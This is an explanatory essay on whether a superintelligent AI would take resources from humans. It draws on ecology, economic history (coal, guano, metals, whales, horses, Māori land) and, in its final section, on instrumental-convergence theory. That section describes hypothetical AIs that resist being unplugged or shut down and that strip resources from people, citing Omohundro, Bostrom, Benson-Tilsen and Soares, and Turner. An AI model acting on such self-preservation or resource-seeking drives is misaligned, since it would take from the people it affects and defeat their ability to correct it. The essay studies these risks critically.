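The losses on land began much earlier. Our World in Data estimates that land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total 100,000 years ago, when essentially all of them were wild. By 10,000 years ago, before farming had spread, the total had fallen to 90 million tonnes. Wild mammals have declined by about 85% since 100,000 years ago. Today people make up 36% of the weight of all mammals, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%.

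These estimates are rough. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that the usual figures for wild herbivores before people spread may be too low, in which case the decline was greater. Researchers also disagree about present-day figures. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) rejected a method that put 158 species of wild mammal at 55 million tonnes, because it gives population sizes far above the scientific consensus. They estimate that all wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes. Livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, so even the higher estimate is less than a tenth of that.

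Large animals have fared worst. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compared the medium-sized and large mammals now living at 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil with those that probably lived there before. The combined weight of these mammals per site had fallen by 77% on average, and big species were the most likely to have vanished. The sites with the most mammals left were in protected areas. *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity* (2026) reports that people have also disproportionately eliminated the larger species on islands. Small animals do better, and rodents and bats make up over 90% of all mammals by number, according to Our World in Data.

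The presence of people greatly affects local wildlife. In a survey of Zambian parks, ranches and game management areas, *Underperformance of African Protected Area Networks* found 268 kilograms of wild hoofed animals per square kilometre where people had settled and 1,755 where they had not. Settlement brings hunting as well as farming, so the gap does not measure competition alone. Money mattered almost as much, with 1,592 kilograms per square kilometre in areas supported by companies or charities and 233 in areas without that support.

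Great apes are the closest living relatives of people and among the most intelligent animals. All seven non-human species are endangered or critically endangered. People clear orangutans' forests for timber and plantations. Bonobos are endangered largely because people hunt them for meat, which counts against the earlier argument that they are safe because people do not want to live in their trees. Living where nobody wants to live protects a species only if people want nothing else from it. Mountain gorillas have done better, and their numbers have risen past 1,000 with care from rangers and vets and income from tourism.

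### Neanderthals

The closest thing in nature to a contest between two highly intelligent species took place in Ice Age Europe. Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years when modern humans spread there about 45,000 years ago. The Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years, though some of their DNA survives in people today.

Timmermann (2020), in *Simulating Neanderthal extinction*, used a computer model to compare three explanations for why Neanderthals died out: abrupt climate change, interbreeding with modern humans and competition with them for food. The model simulates both populations as they spread, meet and mix in the rapidly changing climate of the period. In the full account, *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, the simulated Neanderthals died out at a realistic time and pace only if modern humans were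 considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Climate change mattered in some regions but was not the main cause overall. In a statement from the IBS Center for Climate Physics in South Korea, Timmermann called the Neanderthals' extinction "the first major extinction caused by our own species".

The model does not fully support that conclusion, because Timmermann assumed that modern humans were better at finding food. The result shows how large an advantage would explain the extinction, but not that modern humans had it. *Living on the edge* notes that some prehistorians dispute the idea that the first modern humans in Europe had superior abilities.

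Other evidence for competition is indirect. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that Neanderthals and modern humans exploited similar niches, as competitive exclusion requires. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia 145 ka to 30 ka* reports that the area with a climate suitable for Neanderthals was shrinking. But Neanderthals had survived when it was about as small, roughly 153,000 and 270,000 years ago. The arrival of modern humans is an obvious difference. Neanderthals also seem to have lasted longest in southern Iberia, until perhaps 36,000 years ago, and *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* reports that modern humans had not colonised that region before then.

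Still, the Neanderthals may have disappeared without competition. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, modelled Neanderthal populations that were already small and met no competitors. Inbreeding, chance and Allee effects (the difficulties, such as finding a mate, that slow the growth of sparse populations) could be enough to make them disappear, even if they had the same cognitive and social traits as modern humans. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes how repeated small immigrations of modern humans could have gradually absorbed the Neanderthals.

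Many explanations would each be enough to account for this case, so we can't conclude from it that the cleverer or better-fed species wins. It does suggest that a stronger competitor doesn't have to eliminate the weaker one entirely, because a small, scattered population can disappear by chance. Eight billion people are far from that point, but size alone doesn't protect a population. Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in 1914, after decades of commercial hunting and forest clearance. One species can also absorb another by interbreeding, but machines could not absorb humans this way.

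### Is intelligence decisive?

Richards and colleagues argue that intelligence does not decide which species causes another's extinction. They point to the Late Devonian period, over 350 million years ago, when the rapid spread of plants changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. A more recent example that supports their argument is the brown tree snake, which wiped out most of Guam's forest birds after people accidentally brought it to the island. Few people would consider the snake more intelligent than the birds.

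Richards and colleagues add that, apart from humans, they know of no species that has caused the extinction of a less intelligent one. That is doubtful if we count animals introduced by people, since rats and other introduced predators have helped drive many island species extinct, including snails.

The Devonian example is not very reassuring, though, because it shows that something with no intelligence or hostility can cause a catastrophe just by growing fast and changing the environment, as an industrial expansion might. It also doesn't rule out that intelligence is an advantage. People are not especially strong, fast or fertile for their size, but they have repeatedly raised their own carrying capacity by inventing tools, farming and trade. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, that is the change from 1,000 to 1,250. Intelligence also lets people live in both deserts and forests, which weakens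 the trade-offs that usually leave rivals a refuge.

### Mutualism

Mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both. Richards and colleagues think natural selection will very likely produce mutualism and cooperation between species. They expect a superintelligence to preserve people because it would depend on them, as people depend on plants for oxygen.

Mutualism can restrain even a predator. In the Ethiopian highlands, monkeys called geladas let wolves roam among them, although the wolves could easily take their young. The wolves instead hunt rodents, which they seem to catch more easily near the monkeys. The geladas may gain some protection from other predators. People and bees have a similar but less equal arrangement. People pay to keep hives because bees pollinate crops.

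In both cases the stronger party gets something it cannot get more easily another way. The protection lasts while that remains true, and it may not extend to close relatives of the useful species. Beekeepers look after honeybees, and managed hives have increased worldwide while many wild bee species have declined. An AI's need for human labour would protect people under the same conditions. Working horses lost that kind of protection when machines took over their work.

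Natural selection produces predators and parasites as well as mutualism, so we can't infer from its record which relationship a new pair of species will have. Mutualism usually takes many generations to evolve, during which partners that give too little tend to leave fewer offspring. The first AI able to do without people would not have gone through that process with them.

By weight, livestock are the great success of mutualism. Cattle alone weigh 420 million tonnes, slightly more than all of humanity, according to Scientific American. But people decide what cattle eat, when they breed and when they die. The wild ancestor of cattle, the aurochs, died out in 1627 after habitat loss and centuries of hunting. Its domesticated descendants survived because they were useful to people, who bred them to suit human needs.

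Dogs are a more hopeful example. Together they weigh about 21 million tonnes, roughly as much as all wild land mammals, and most pet dogs do little work. People feed them because they like them. A species that cares even a little about another can keep it alive in large numbers, and Christiano thinks AI might do this for humans. But people came to like dogs over thousands of years of living with them, and bred them to be easier to live with.

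### Which group people resemble

The species that do well beside humans tend to be small and fast-breeding, like rats, or useful, like cattle. Others live in places with little that people want, such as the deep sea. Some large animals survive because people have chosen to protect them.

People share many biological traits with the animals that fare badly. Ecologists often count any animal over about 45 kilograms as megafauna, and most adults weigh more than that. A woman can have at most about one pregnancy a year, and her children take well over a decade to mature. People also live mainly on good land near fresh water and need large areas of farmland for food. But at present they are extremely useful to AI systems, and in that respect they are more like honeybees than gorillas.

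But people have options that no other animal has had. They can foresee a competitor, organise against it, own property, make agreements and decide whether to build the competitor at all. These abilities matter most while people still control the economy, and they would matter less against an opponent that was much better at planning and persuasion.

Examples of peaceful coexistence also suffer from survivorship bias. Elephants, bees and gnats still live beside humans, so they come to mind more easily than extinct species such as mammoths and giant ground sloths. Bellard and colleagues estimate that as many as 400 species of bird died out in prehistoric times alone. Some surviving species may also be heading for extinction, since a species can decline for generations after the change that doomed it. There is also a bias in the other direction, because extinctions like the dodo's are famous,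 while nobody records the millions of species that human expansion has barely touched.

Ecology is an even weaker guide to what an AI would want. Animals' appetites can be satisfied, and crowding, disease and predators limit most populations. In the equations, a species can coexist with a rival only if it limits itself before taking everything the rival needs. A lion stops hunting when it has eaten enough, but a logging company keeps cutting after its owners have enough wood for their own houses, because it can sell the rest and spend the money on something else.

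## History: what past changes of technology did to resources and to those who depended on them

Economic history mostly supports the third premise of the sceptical argument, that running out of resources did not stop past technological changes. People have forecast shortages of coal, fertiliser and metals, and each time industry kept growing. But those forecasts were about industrial societies' own supplies. The fear about superintelligence is about a weaker party's supplies, so it also matters what happened to people and animals when others had the new technology.

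### Coal and the forecast of 1865

A lack of wood for charcoal helped make coal Elizabethan England's main fuel, according to *UK emissions fall 2.4% in 2025 as coal hits 400-year low* (Evans and Nam, 2026). Historians disagree about how widespread the shortage was, because wood could be expensive near towns while distant forests stood uncut. Either way, people switched because coal shipped from Newcastle became a cheaper way to heat a house in London than firewood, which was bulky and had to be carted from farther and farther away. London took in 216,000 tons of coal in 1650 and 3.6 million in 1850, according to *The Coal Question*, by the economist William Stanley Jevons.

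Jevons published his book in 1865 because he feared that coal, in its turn, would become too expensive for Britain. Miners would have to dig deeper, and he expected coal from an average depth of 2,000 feet to double the price of fuel. He is often remembered for predicting that the country would run out of coal, but he called its mines "literally inexhaustible".

Jevons assumed that British coal use would keep growing by 3.5% a year. At that rate, it would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to about 2.6 billion tons in 1961. Over 110 years the total would be about 100 billion tons, more than the 83 billion that the geologist Edward Hull had estimated lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons concluded that such growth could not last and that Britain would feel the slowdown within a century.

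He also saw that a larger stock of coal would last only slightly longer. If consumption grew 3.5% a year, 83 billion tons would last about 104 years, and 50% more coal would add only 11 or 12 years.

British coal output kept growing for half a century, but more slowly than in Jevons's table. Output was 86 million tons in 1861, according to *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (FRED) data series. It peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019), after growing by about 2.3% a year. British coal use peaked in 1956, at 221 million tonnes. Jevons's table gives 2,600 million tons for 1961. Hansard's *Consumption estimates* shows that the minister of power was then defending a plan for at least 200 million tons of mining capacity in 1965.

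The UK has burned about 25 billion tonnes of coal since 1850, according to Electric Insights' *The UK leads the world in phasing out coal power* (2024). That is a quarter of Jevons's hypothetical total. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026) estimates that 3.8 billion tonnes are still worth mining. Miners dug 120,000 tonnes in 2025, and at that rate the remainder would last about 32,000 years.

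Jevons was wrong mainly about substitutes and imports. He thought that nothing more powerful would replace coal, and he called importing it a commercial absurdity. Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* attributes coal's decline in Britain after 1956 to North Sea gas, the end of steam railways, globalisation and the loss of heavy industry. Since 2001 Britain has imported more coal than it has mined, and its largest supplier in 2025 was Colombia. But Jevons was right that other countries would overtake Britain's coal output and that its industrial supremacy would end.

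### Why efficiency can increase use

Jevons is best remembered for arguing that using fuel more efficiently increases consumption, contrary to those who expected better engines to save coal. Economists now call this effect *rebound*. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, iron becomes cheaper and people buy more of it. Investors then build more furnaces, which together can burn more coal than the old ones did. By his figures, steam engines became at least ten times as efficient in less than a century, while coal use soared.

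Whether efficiency saves fuel depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose fuel is the only cost of some useful work, and efficiency rises by a factor *e*. The work then costs 1/*e* as much as before. If *s* is the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more of the work people want as it gets cheaper, they will want *e*ˢ times as much of it. Fuel use therefore changes by a factor of:

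*e*ˢ / *e* = *e*⁽ˢ⁻¹⁾

Greater efficiency raises total fuel use only if *s* is greater than 1. If efficiency doubles and *s* is 1.5, people want 2.8 times as much work and fuel use rises by 41%. If *s* is 0.5, they want 1.4 times as much work and fuel use falls by 29%.

Jevons was probably right about steam power in the nineteenth century, when there seemed to be no limit to the pumps, looms and locomotives it could drive. Home heating has worked differently, since few people want their living room at 30 °C, even if gas is cheap. Evans and Nam estimate that British gas demand has fallen by nearly two-fifths since 2010, and that better boilers and insulation in homes account for a third of the fall.

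The difference matters because a superintelligence would probably be very good at getting more out of each joule. Each gain in efficiency would spare resources if its wants resembled the demand for warm rooms, but would give it a reason to use more if they resembled the demand for steam power.

### Nitrogen from islands, deserts and air

One fertiliser deposit did run out. Crops need nitrogen in a form their roots can absorb, and in the 1840s European farmers began buying guano, seabird droppings that had built up over thousands of years on dry islands off Peru. Peru exported roughly 12 million tons in four decades, and by the 1870s the best deposits were gone.

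Farmers turned to sodium nitrate from the Atacama Desert, which Chile won from Peru and Bolivia in a war that began in 1879. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that nitrate might also run out within decades and leave wheat-eating countries short of bread. He urged chemists to find a way to take nitrogen from the air. Fritz Haber demonstrated one in 1909, and Carl Bosch's team at the chemical company BASF had a factory running by 1913.

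The Haber–Bosch process makes ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. About half the world's people now depend on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. The air holds about 4 million billion tonnes of nitrogen, so the supply will not run out, but most of the hydrogen comes from natural gas and coal. Like many substitutions, the process solved a shortage of one material by using a lot of energy.

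Synthetic ammonia also ruined the old suppliers of nitrate. Chile still had plenty in the ground, but buyers no longer needed it, so the miners lost their living and the mining towns of the Atacama emptied.

Some resources were exhausted before people found a replacement. After decades of overfishing, Canada closed the cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Shoppers elsewhere could buy other fish or meat, but that did little to help the fishing villages.

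### Metals and a famous bet

Shortages often ease on their own, mainly because prices rise. When a metal becomes scarce and expensive, manufacturers use less of it or switch to another material. Mining companies can afford to explore and to mine poorer ores, and inventors have more to gain from finding alternatives. The economist Julian Simon believed that these responses would outpace depletion in the long run, while the biologist Paul Ehrlich believed that the population would grow too fast for them to keep up.

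In 1980 Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich bet on whether five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) describes the terms. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they staked $200 on each. If the combined price rose after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.

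Simon had also been lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet for all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61% of them. He would have won 59% of bets lasting 25 years. The decade from 1980 was among the 15 worst for metal prices. In the published version, Kiel and colleagues found that the best was 1998 to 2008, when China was industrialising rapidly. *Better lucky than good* treats the bet as a short sale, a trade that makes money if an asset loses value. In effect, Simon bet against five metals shortly before their prices slumped.

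Our World in Data finds that Simon and Ehrlich would have won about equally often if each metal were counted separately in each calendar decade. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, extends the original bet to 2024 and finds only copper and chromium above their 1980 prices. If the bet starts in 1900, the result reverses, and only copper and nickel are cheaper in 2024. Even then, Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 of those 124 years.

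*From Boom to Bust* (Jacks, 2017) separates slow price trends from cycles that can last decades, and finds that crops have tended to become cheaper while fuels have become more expensive. The overall trend depends on how much weight each commodity gets. Jacks (2024) weights 42 commodities by the value of their production in 1975 and finds that their real prices rose by 41% between 1900 and 2023, or 0.28% a year. Kirchner reports that most studies before 2000 had found a downward trend.

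Even a 41% rise is small compared with the growth in output. The world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel as in 1900. Wages in industrial countries rose several times over in the same period, so an hour's work now buys far more metal. The record favours Simon's view that growth would not soon make materials ruinously scarce.

But a price measures how hard it is for buyers to get something. It reflects little of what happened to people living above the ore, unless they owned the land or could make the mining company pay compensation. Flat prices are also less reassuring if wages fall, as they might if machines did most of the work.

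### New sources on top of old ones

The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *More and More and More* that new energy sources have added to the old ones, and that the usual account, in which coal replaced wood and oil then replaced coal, is mostly wrong. People burn about 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year, three times as much as a century ago, and get twice as much energy from it as from nuclear fission. Miners have dug 95% of history's coal since 1900. Fressoz thinks historians missed this because they looked at each fuel's share of total energy use, which can shrink even as people use more of that fuel.

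Fressoz adds that energy sources depend on one another. In the CNRS News interview *The myth of energy transition* (2025), he explains that British coal mines in the early twentieth century used 3 to 4.5 million cubic metres of timber a year to hold up their tunnels. A century earlier, the whole country had burned 3.6 million cubic metres as firewood. Oil use similarly depends on coal, because oil powers vehicles made of steel, and steelworks burn about a billion tonnes of coal a year.

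These totals don't account for population, which has roughly quadrupled in the past century, so people burn less wood per head than they did. The poorest third of humanity still cook with much of the firewood because they cannot afford the newer fuels. Some places have also given up a fuel almost completely. British coal use, for example, is now 99.6% below its peak. Fressoz claims that the past offers few examples of a transition, not that one is impossible.

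His argument still weakens the hope, which sceptics sometimes attach to the third premise, that better technology would lead an AI to leave our resources alone. When industry found a better resource, it usually kept using the old one wherever that was still worthwhile, often to build the new system. An industrial expansion that ended with solar collectors in space could first need a great deal of metal, water and power from Earth.

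### Do richer societies use less?

Smith is more optimistic and claims that people burden the Earth's resources less as they get richer. The best test of this claim is the *material footprint*, the weight of all raw materials extracted worldwide to supply what a country's people consume. It includes ore mined abroad for imported cars, which a country's own mining statistics leave out.

Estimates from the UN Environment Programme do not support the claim in its general form. The world extracted about 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and about 107 billion in 2024, a rise from about 8 to about 13 tonnes per person. People in high-income countries have a material footprint of about 24 tonnes each, six times that of people in low-income countries. That footprint has roughly levelled off since 2000, so Smith is right that consumption of goods can stop growing, but it stopped at a high level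 and the rest of the world is still catching up.

Some environmental burdens have fallen. Evans and Nam calculate that British greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were 54% below their 1990 level, while the economy had nearly doubled in size. Moving factories abroad explains some of the early progress, because emissions from everything the British consumed, including imports, kept rising until 2007, though they have fallen since. Britain cut its emissions largely by closing coal-fired power stations, helped by the law and the falling cost of renewable energy.

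Consumption of goods levels off partly because a family with a warm house and two cars may spend its next pay rise on services, such as restaurants or piano lessons. An economy of machines building machines has no obvious equivalent to this shift from goods to services.

### Whales after petroleum

Whales, horses and colonised peoples all lost out to a party with better technology. We can't tell from these cases how often that happens, because they are few and are famous partly for the size of the losses. A different selection might show less harm. The stronger party was also human every time, with human appetites and scruples. Still, even a few clear exceptions are enough to refute the claim that abundance by itself protects the weaker party.

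People often cite whales as an example of technology saving nature. In the early nineteenth century people burned whale oil in lamps, and the American whaling fleet peaked in the 1840s at over 700 ships. After the first successful oil well in Pennsylvania in 1859, cheap kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, and the fleet shrank. Fressoz names whale oil as one of the very few energy sources that have disappeared.

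Yet whalers killed most of their whales after that. Using sailing ships, they killed some 300,000 sperm whales over about two centuries. In the twentieth century they killed about 760,000 sperm whales, and nearly 2.9 million whales of all species.

New technology made whales easier to catch and gave people new uses for them. Blue and fin whales were too fast for sailing ships and usually sank when they died. Steam-powered catchers could keep up with them, and from the late 1860s Norwegian whalers had a cannon that fired an exploding harpoon on a line. In the early twentieth century chemists learned to harden whale oil into a solid fat, which manufacturers used in soap and margarine. In the 1930–31 season, whalers in the Antarctic killed over 29,000 blue whales. About 240,000 blue whales had lived in those waters before whaling, and by the early 1970s only a few hundred were left.

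Petroleum gave sperm whales some relief for a few decades because it removed one reason to hunt them, but it also fuelled the ships that later hunted them for other reasons. Whalers kept going even though the world had plenty of vegetable oil by then, because a whale was still worth more than it cost to catch. Whales were the resource, so whaling was closer to predation than to competition. It resembles Soares's case of an AI that burns the biosphere as well as collecting sunlight.

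Scarcity and opposition to whaling finally saved the largest whales. As the animals grew rare, whaling became unprofitable for most countries. In 1982, after most of the loss had already happened, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial hunting. Many populations have since grown.

### Horses after the tractor

People stopped relying on horses for work, though not because they wanted the horses' feed. Around 1915, the United States had about 26 million horses and mules, which pulled ploughs, wagons and streetcars. Farmers grew feed for them on about 90 million acres, roughly a quarter of the country's cropland, or about 3.5 acres per animal.

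Tractors, cars and lorries did the work of horses and mules more cheaply. American farms had about 250,000 tractors in 1920 and over 3 million in 1950. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained, a fall of nearly 90%. Owners sold many for slaughter, but numbers fell mainly because they stopped breeding replacements.

Tractors do not eat hay, so they did not compete with horses for feed, and more land was available per horse than ever. But the land belonged to farmers, and the horses had no claim to it or to the feed it could grow. Farmers had grown oats on it because the horses' work was worth the feed. When that was no longer true, farmers used the land to grow food for people and other livestock, or let it go to other uses.

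The United States now has over 6 million horses. The 1960 figure counted only animals on farms, so the two are not quite comparable, but numbers have clearly recovered somewhat. Most of these horses are kept for riding, racing and showing, and a smaller number work on ranches or for the Amish, who avoid tractors for religious reasons. As Americans grew richer, more of them could afford to keep a large animal just because they liked it.

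Unlike horses, people can own land and vote, and British coal miners show how much this can help. The industry employed 1.19 million people in 1920 and 699 in 2019, according to Our World in Data, an even steeper fall than the horses'. Many mining towns have stayed poor, but the miners and their families did not lose their food supply, because other employers needed workers and former miners had votes and a claim to public support. If AI could do every job, employers would no longer need workers, and the other protections would depend on people keeping political power and property.

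### Māori land

Colonisation comes closer to resource competition in the strict sense, because settlers and existing inhabitants wanted the same land. New Zealand is a well-documented case. When James Cook arrived in 1769, perhaps 100,000 Māori lived there, fewer than one for every two square kilometres. Many settlers later took this low density to mean that there was land to spare.

In 1840 representatives of the British Crown and more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. It guaranteed Māori possession of their lands for as long as they wished to keep them. About 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand at the time. By 1896 there were about 700,000 Europeans and only 42,000 Māori.

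| Year | Share of the North Island in Māori hands |
|---|---|
| 1860 | about 80% |
| 1910 | about 27% |
| 2000 | about 4% |

The Crown had bought most of the South Island even earlier. In one purchase in 1848, it paid £2,000 for about 13.5 million acres and left the sellers with far smaller reserves than they had expected.

Disease probably killed more Māori than settlers did, and wars between Māori tribes who had acquired muskets killed thousands before 1840. Māori lost their land in several ways. After fighting broke out in the 1860s, the government confiscated over 3 million acres. From 1865, a new court turned shared tribal ownership into titles that a few named people could sell. Owners often went into debt to pay for surveys and long court hearings, then sold land to repay it. Much of the transfer was therefore legal under the settlers' rules, and many individual sales were formally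 voluntary.

Settlers' technology made New Zealand's land more attractive to them. In 1882 a refrigerated ship carried frozen meat from New Zealand to London, which meant that pasture there could feed British cities. The country's food output rose greatly, but most of the gain went to those who now held the land. The growing wealth that sceptics point to is the total, and a weaker party can lose its share while the total grows.

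Māori survived, however, and their population began to recover around 1900 and is now about 900,000. Since the 1990s the government has returned some land and paid compensation for breaches of the treaty. Māori had pressed the treaty as a legal and moral claim for a century and a half, and settlers' descendants eventually accepted much of it. But Māori and settlers were the same species and lived under the same courts, and neither would necessarily be true of people and a superintelligence.

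### Treaties, trade and distance

Tonga, another Polynesian society, kept its land. Its king, George Tupou I, had united the islands and wanted foreign powers to recognise them as a state. In 1875 he issued a constitution that forbade the sale of land, and he later made treaties with Germany, Britain and the United States. Britain took charge of Tonga's foreign affairs in 1900, but the monarchy and the land law survived, and Tonga became fully independent in 1970. About 100,000 people live there today, nearly all of them Tongan.

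It is hard to tell how much the law contributed. Tonga has about 750 square kilometres of land, less than a three-hundredth of New Zealand's area, and is too hot for the sheep farming that drew settlers to New Zealand. Several powers with an interest in the islands also each preferred an independent Tonga to one that belonged to a rival. A treaty is easier to keep when breaking it would gain little and might cause trouble with a third party. People could be protected from an AI in the same way if taking their land were hardly worth the effort, or if other powerful AIs would object.

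Trade can protect a people too, at least while it lasts. From 1670 the Hudson's Bay Company held a royal monopoly on trade in the lands that drain into Hudson Bay, in what is now Canada. It relied on Cree and other Indigenous trappers for furs, above all beaver. For most of the next two centuries it had little reason to bring in farmers, who would have cleared the forest and driven off the game. The trade spread guns and smallpox, but most of the land stayed in Indigenous hands.

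In 1870 the company transferred its territory to Canada, whose government wanted farms and a railway to the Pacific. Between 1871 and 1877 officials negotiated seven treaties that opened the southern plains and much of the surrounding country to settlers. By about 1880 hunters had nearly wiped out the bison on the Canadian plains, and the people who had depended on the bison were starving. The government had food but withheld rations from some bands until they moved to reserves.

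## Theory: why an agent with any goal might want more resources, and how much more

A superintelligence might have very different goals from those of the whalers, farmers and settlers of the past, so several researchers have tried to predict its behaviour without knowing its final goal. They make a good case that more resources would help with almost any goal. It is harder to establish how far an AI would go to get them, which depends partly on whether its goal can be satisfied.

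### From a chess robot to a general thesis

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone counteracts them. One is to acquire resources. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play while unplugged, so it tries to stop people from unplugging it. More space, time, matter and usable energy would help it play, so it tries to get those too, and its goal gives it no reason to care who gets hurt.

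Omohundro also expected such machines to become more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles and wasting money on fares. An AI that can rewrite its own software would want to remove such inconsistencies. Omohundro concluded that it would end up maximising *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. But consistency doesn't limit what an agent can value. An AI could consistently want very little, or want to leave people alone.

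In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a very intelligent AI would be kind or modest. But he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue survival and resources, since both would help with most final goals.

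Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could want a lot of resources even if it had no rivals. People seek much of their wealth for status, but an AI could use matter and energy to build faster computers, backup systems or defences. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use resources from other stars to work out how best to run that planet and to guard it. Each addition might bring much less benefit than the last, but it would also take much less effort to obtain, because a single space probe that could copy itself would be enough to begin colonising much of the observable universe.

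Bostrom acknowledges that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or for one whose rivals have already taken everything within reach. His argument is therefore strongest for a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious competitors. An AI in the early stages of an industrial expansion might have neither advantage.

### A theorem about taking resources

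Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematics. Their model universe has n regions, and the agent's total value is the sum of the values it places on the state of each region:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent spends resources to act in a region. Some actions produce new resources, which it can then use anywhere. It chooses the plan that leads to the most valuable final state.

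Suppose people live in one of the regions. Let u be the most value the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from the people's region, and let v be the value it can get from them with those resources. Let D be the largest difference that the state of the people's region can make to the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that taking the resources pays for itself, as when solar panels return the energy that went into making them. They prove that every optimal plan takes some resources from the people's region if:

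v > u + D

An agent that is indifferent to the people's region has D = 0, so any gain at all is enough.

They illustrate this with a universe made of bits, in which the agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent starts with no energy and wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which contains four 0s. Using only its own region, it must burn two bits to change the other two, so u = 2. If the people's region also has four bits, the agent can burn those instead and change all four of its own, so v = 4. An indifferent agent will therefore burn the people's bits, but one that values leaving their region intact at 3 will not, because 2 + 3 is more than 4.

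However, an agent can care about a region without caring about the people in it. In another version of the example, the agent wants 1s in every region, including the one where the people live. It still doesn't leave the people alone, because it changes their region's 0s to 1s or burns them for energy.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who thinks resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply, as Soares does elsewhere, that an indifferent AI would strip the Earth as well unless doing so took more resources than it yielded. They doubt it would, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things.

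This is a sound reply to the bare claim that resources are abundant, but the theorem is weaker than it may look. Taking "some resources" could mean anything from putting one solar panel in a desert to stripping the whole region. The agent in the model also knows exactly what its actions will do, so it never has to weigh a gain against the risk of failure. It can wait as long as necessary to benefit from an investment, whereas an AI with a deadline would have less use for a power station that took ten years to build. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model is poorly suited to several powerful agents competing for the same resources.

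### Theorems about keeping options open

The best-known theorems are about power rather than resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A *reward function* R gives each state a number, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

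Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front turns a total over time into an average per step.

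Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. If the agent can never leave its current state, as when someone has shut it down, its power is 1/2, the average reward. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

In their main theorem, Turner and colleagues compare two sets of long-run outcomes, one of which contains a copy of the other. They prove that for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single outcome, while staying on leaves many outcomes open, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

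Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give an example from Pac-Man in which a player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Dying is best in two of them, and surviving is best in the other four.

They also extend the theorem to agents that don't choose optimally. Their condition is that the decision procedure is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If each setting that leads to outcomes in set A corresponds to n distinct settings that lead to set B, then:

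number of settings favouring B ≥ n × number of settings favouring A

A procedure isn't retargetable if it always takes the same action or is too weak to reach the alternatives. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have sent it anywhere else. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable, and therefore more inclined to seek power.

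None of this proves that an AI would take resources from people. Turner and colleagues offer that only as a conjecture about patient agents, and they say they don't yet understand when agents that seek power would disempower others. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner warns that AIs with badly specified objectives would compete with people for limited resources. That warning relies on further assumptions about what the AIs would want and could do.

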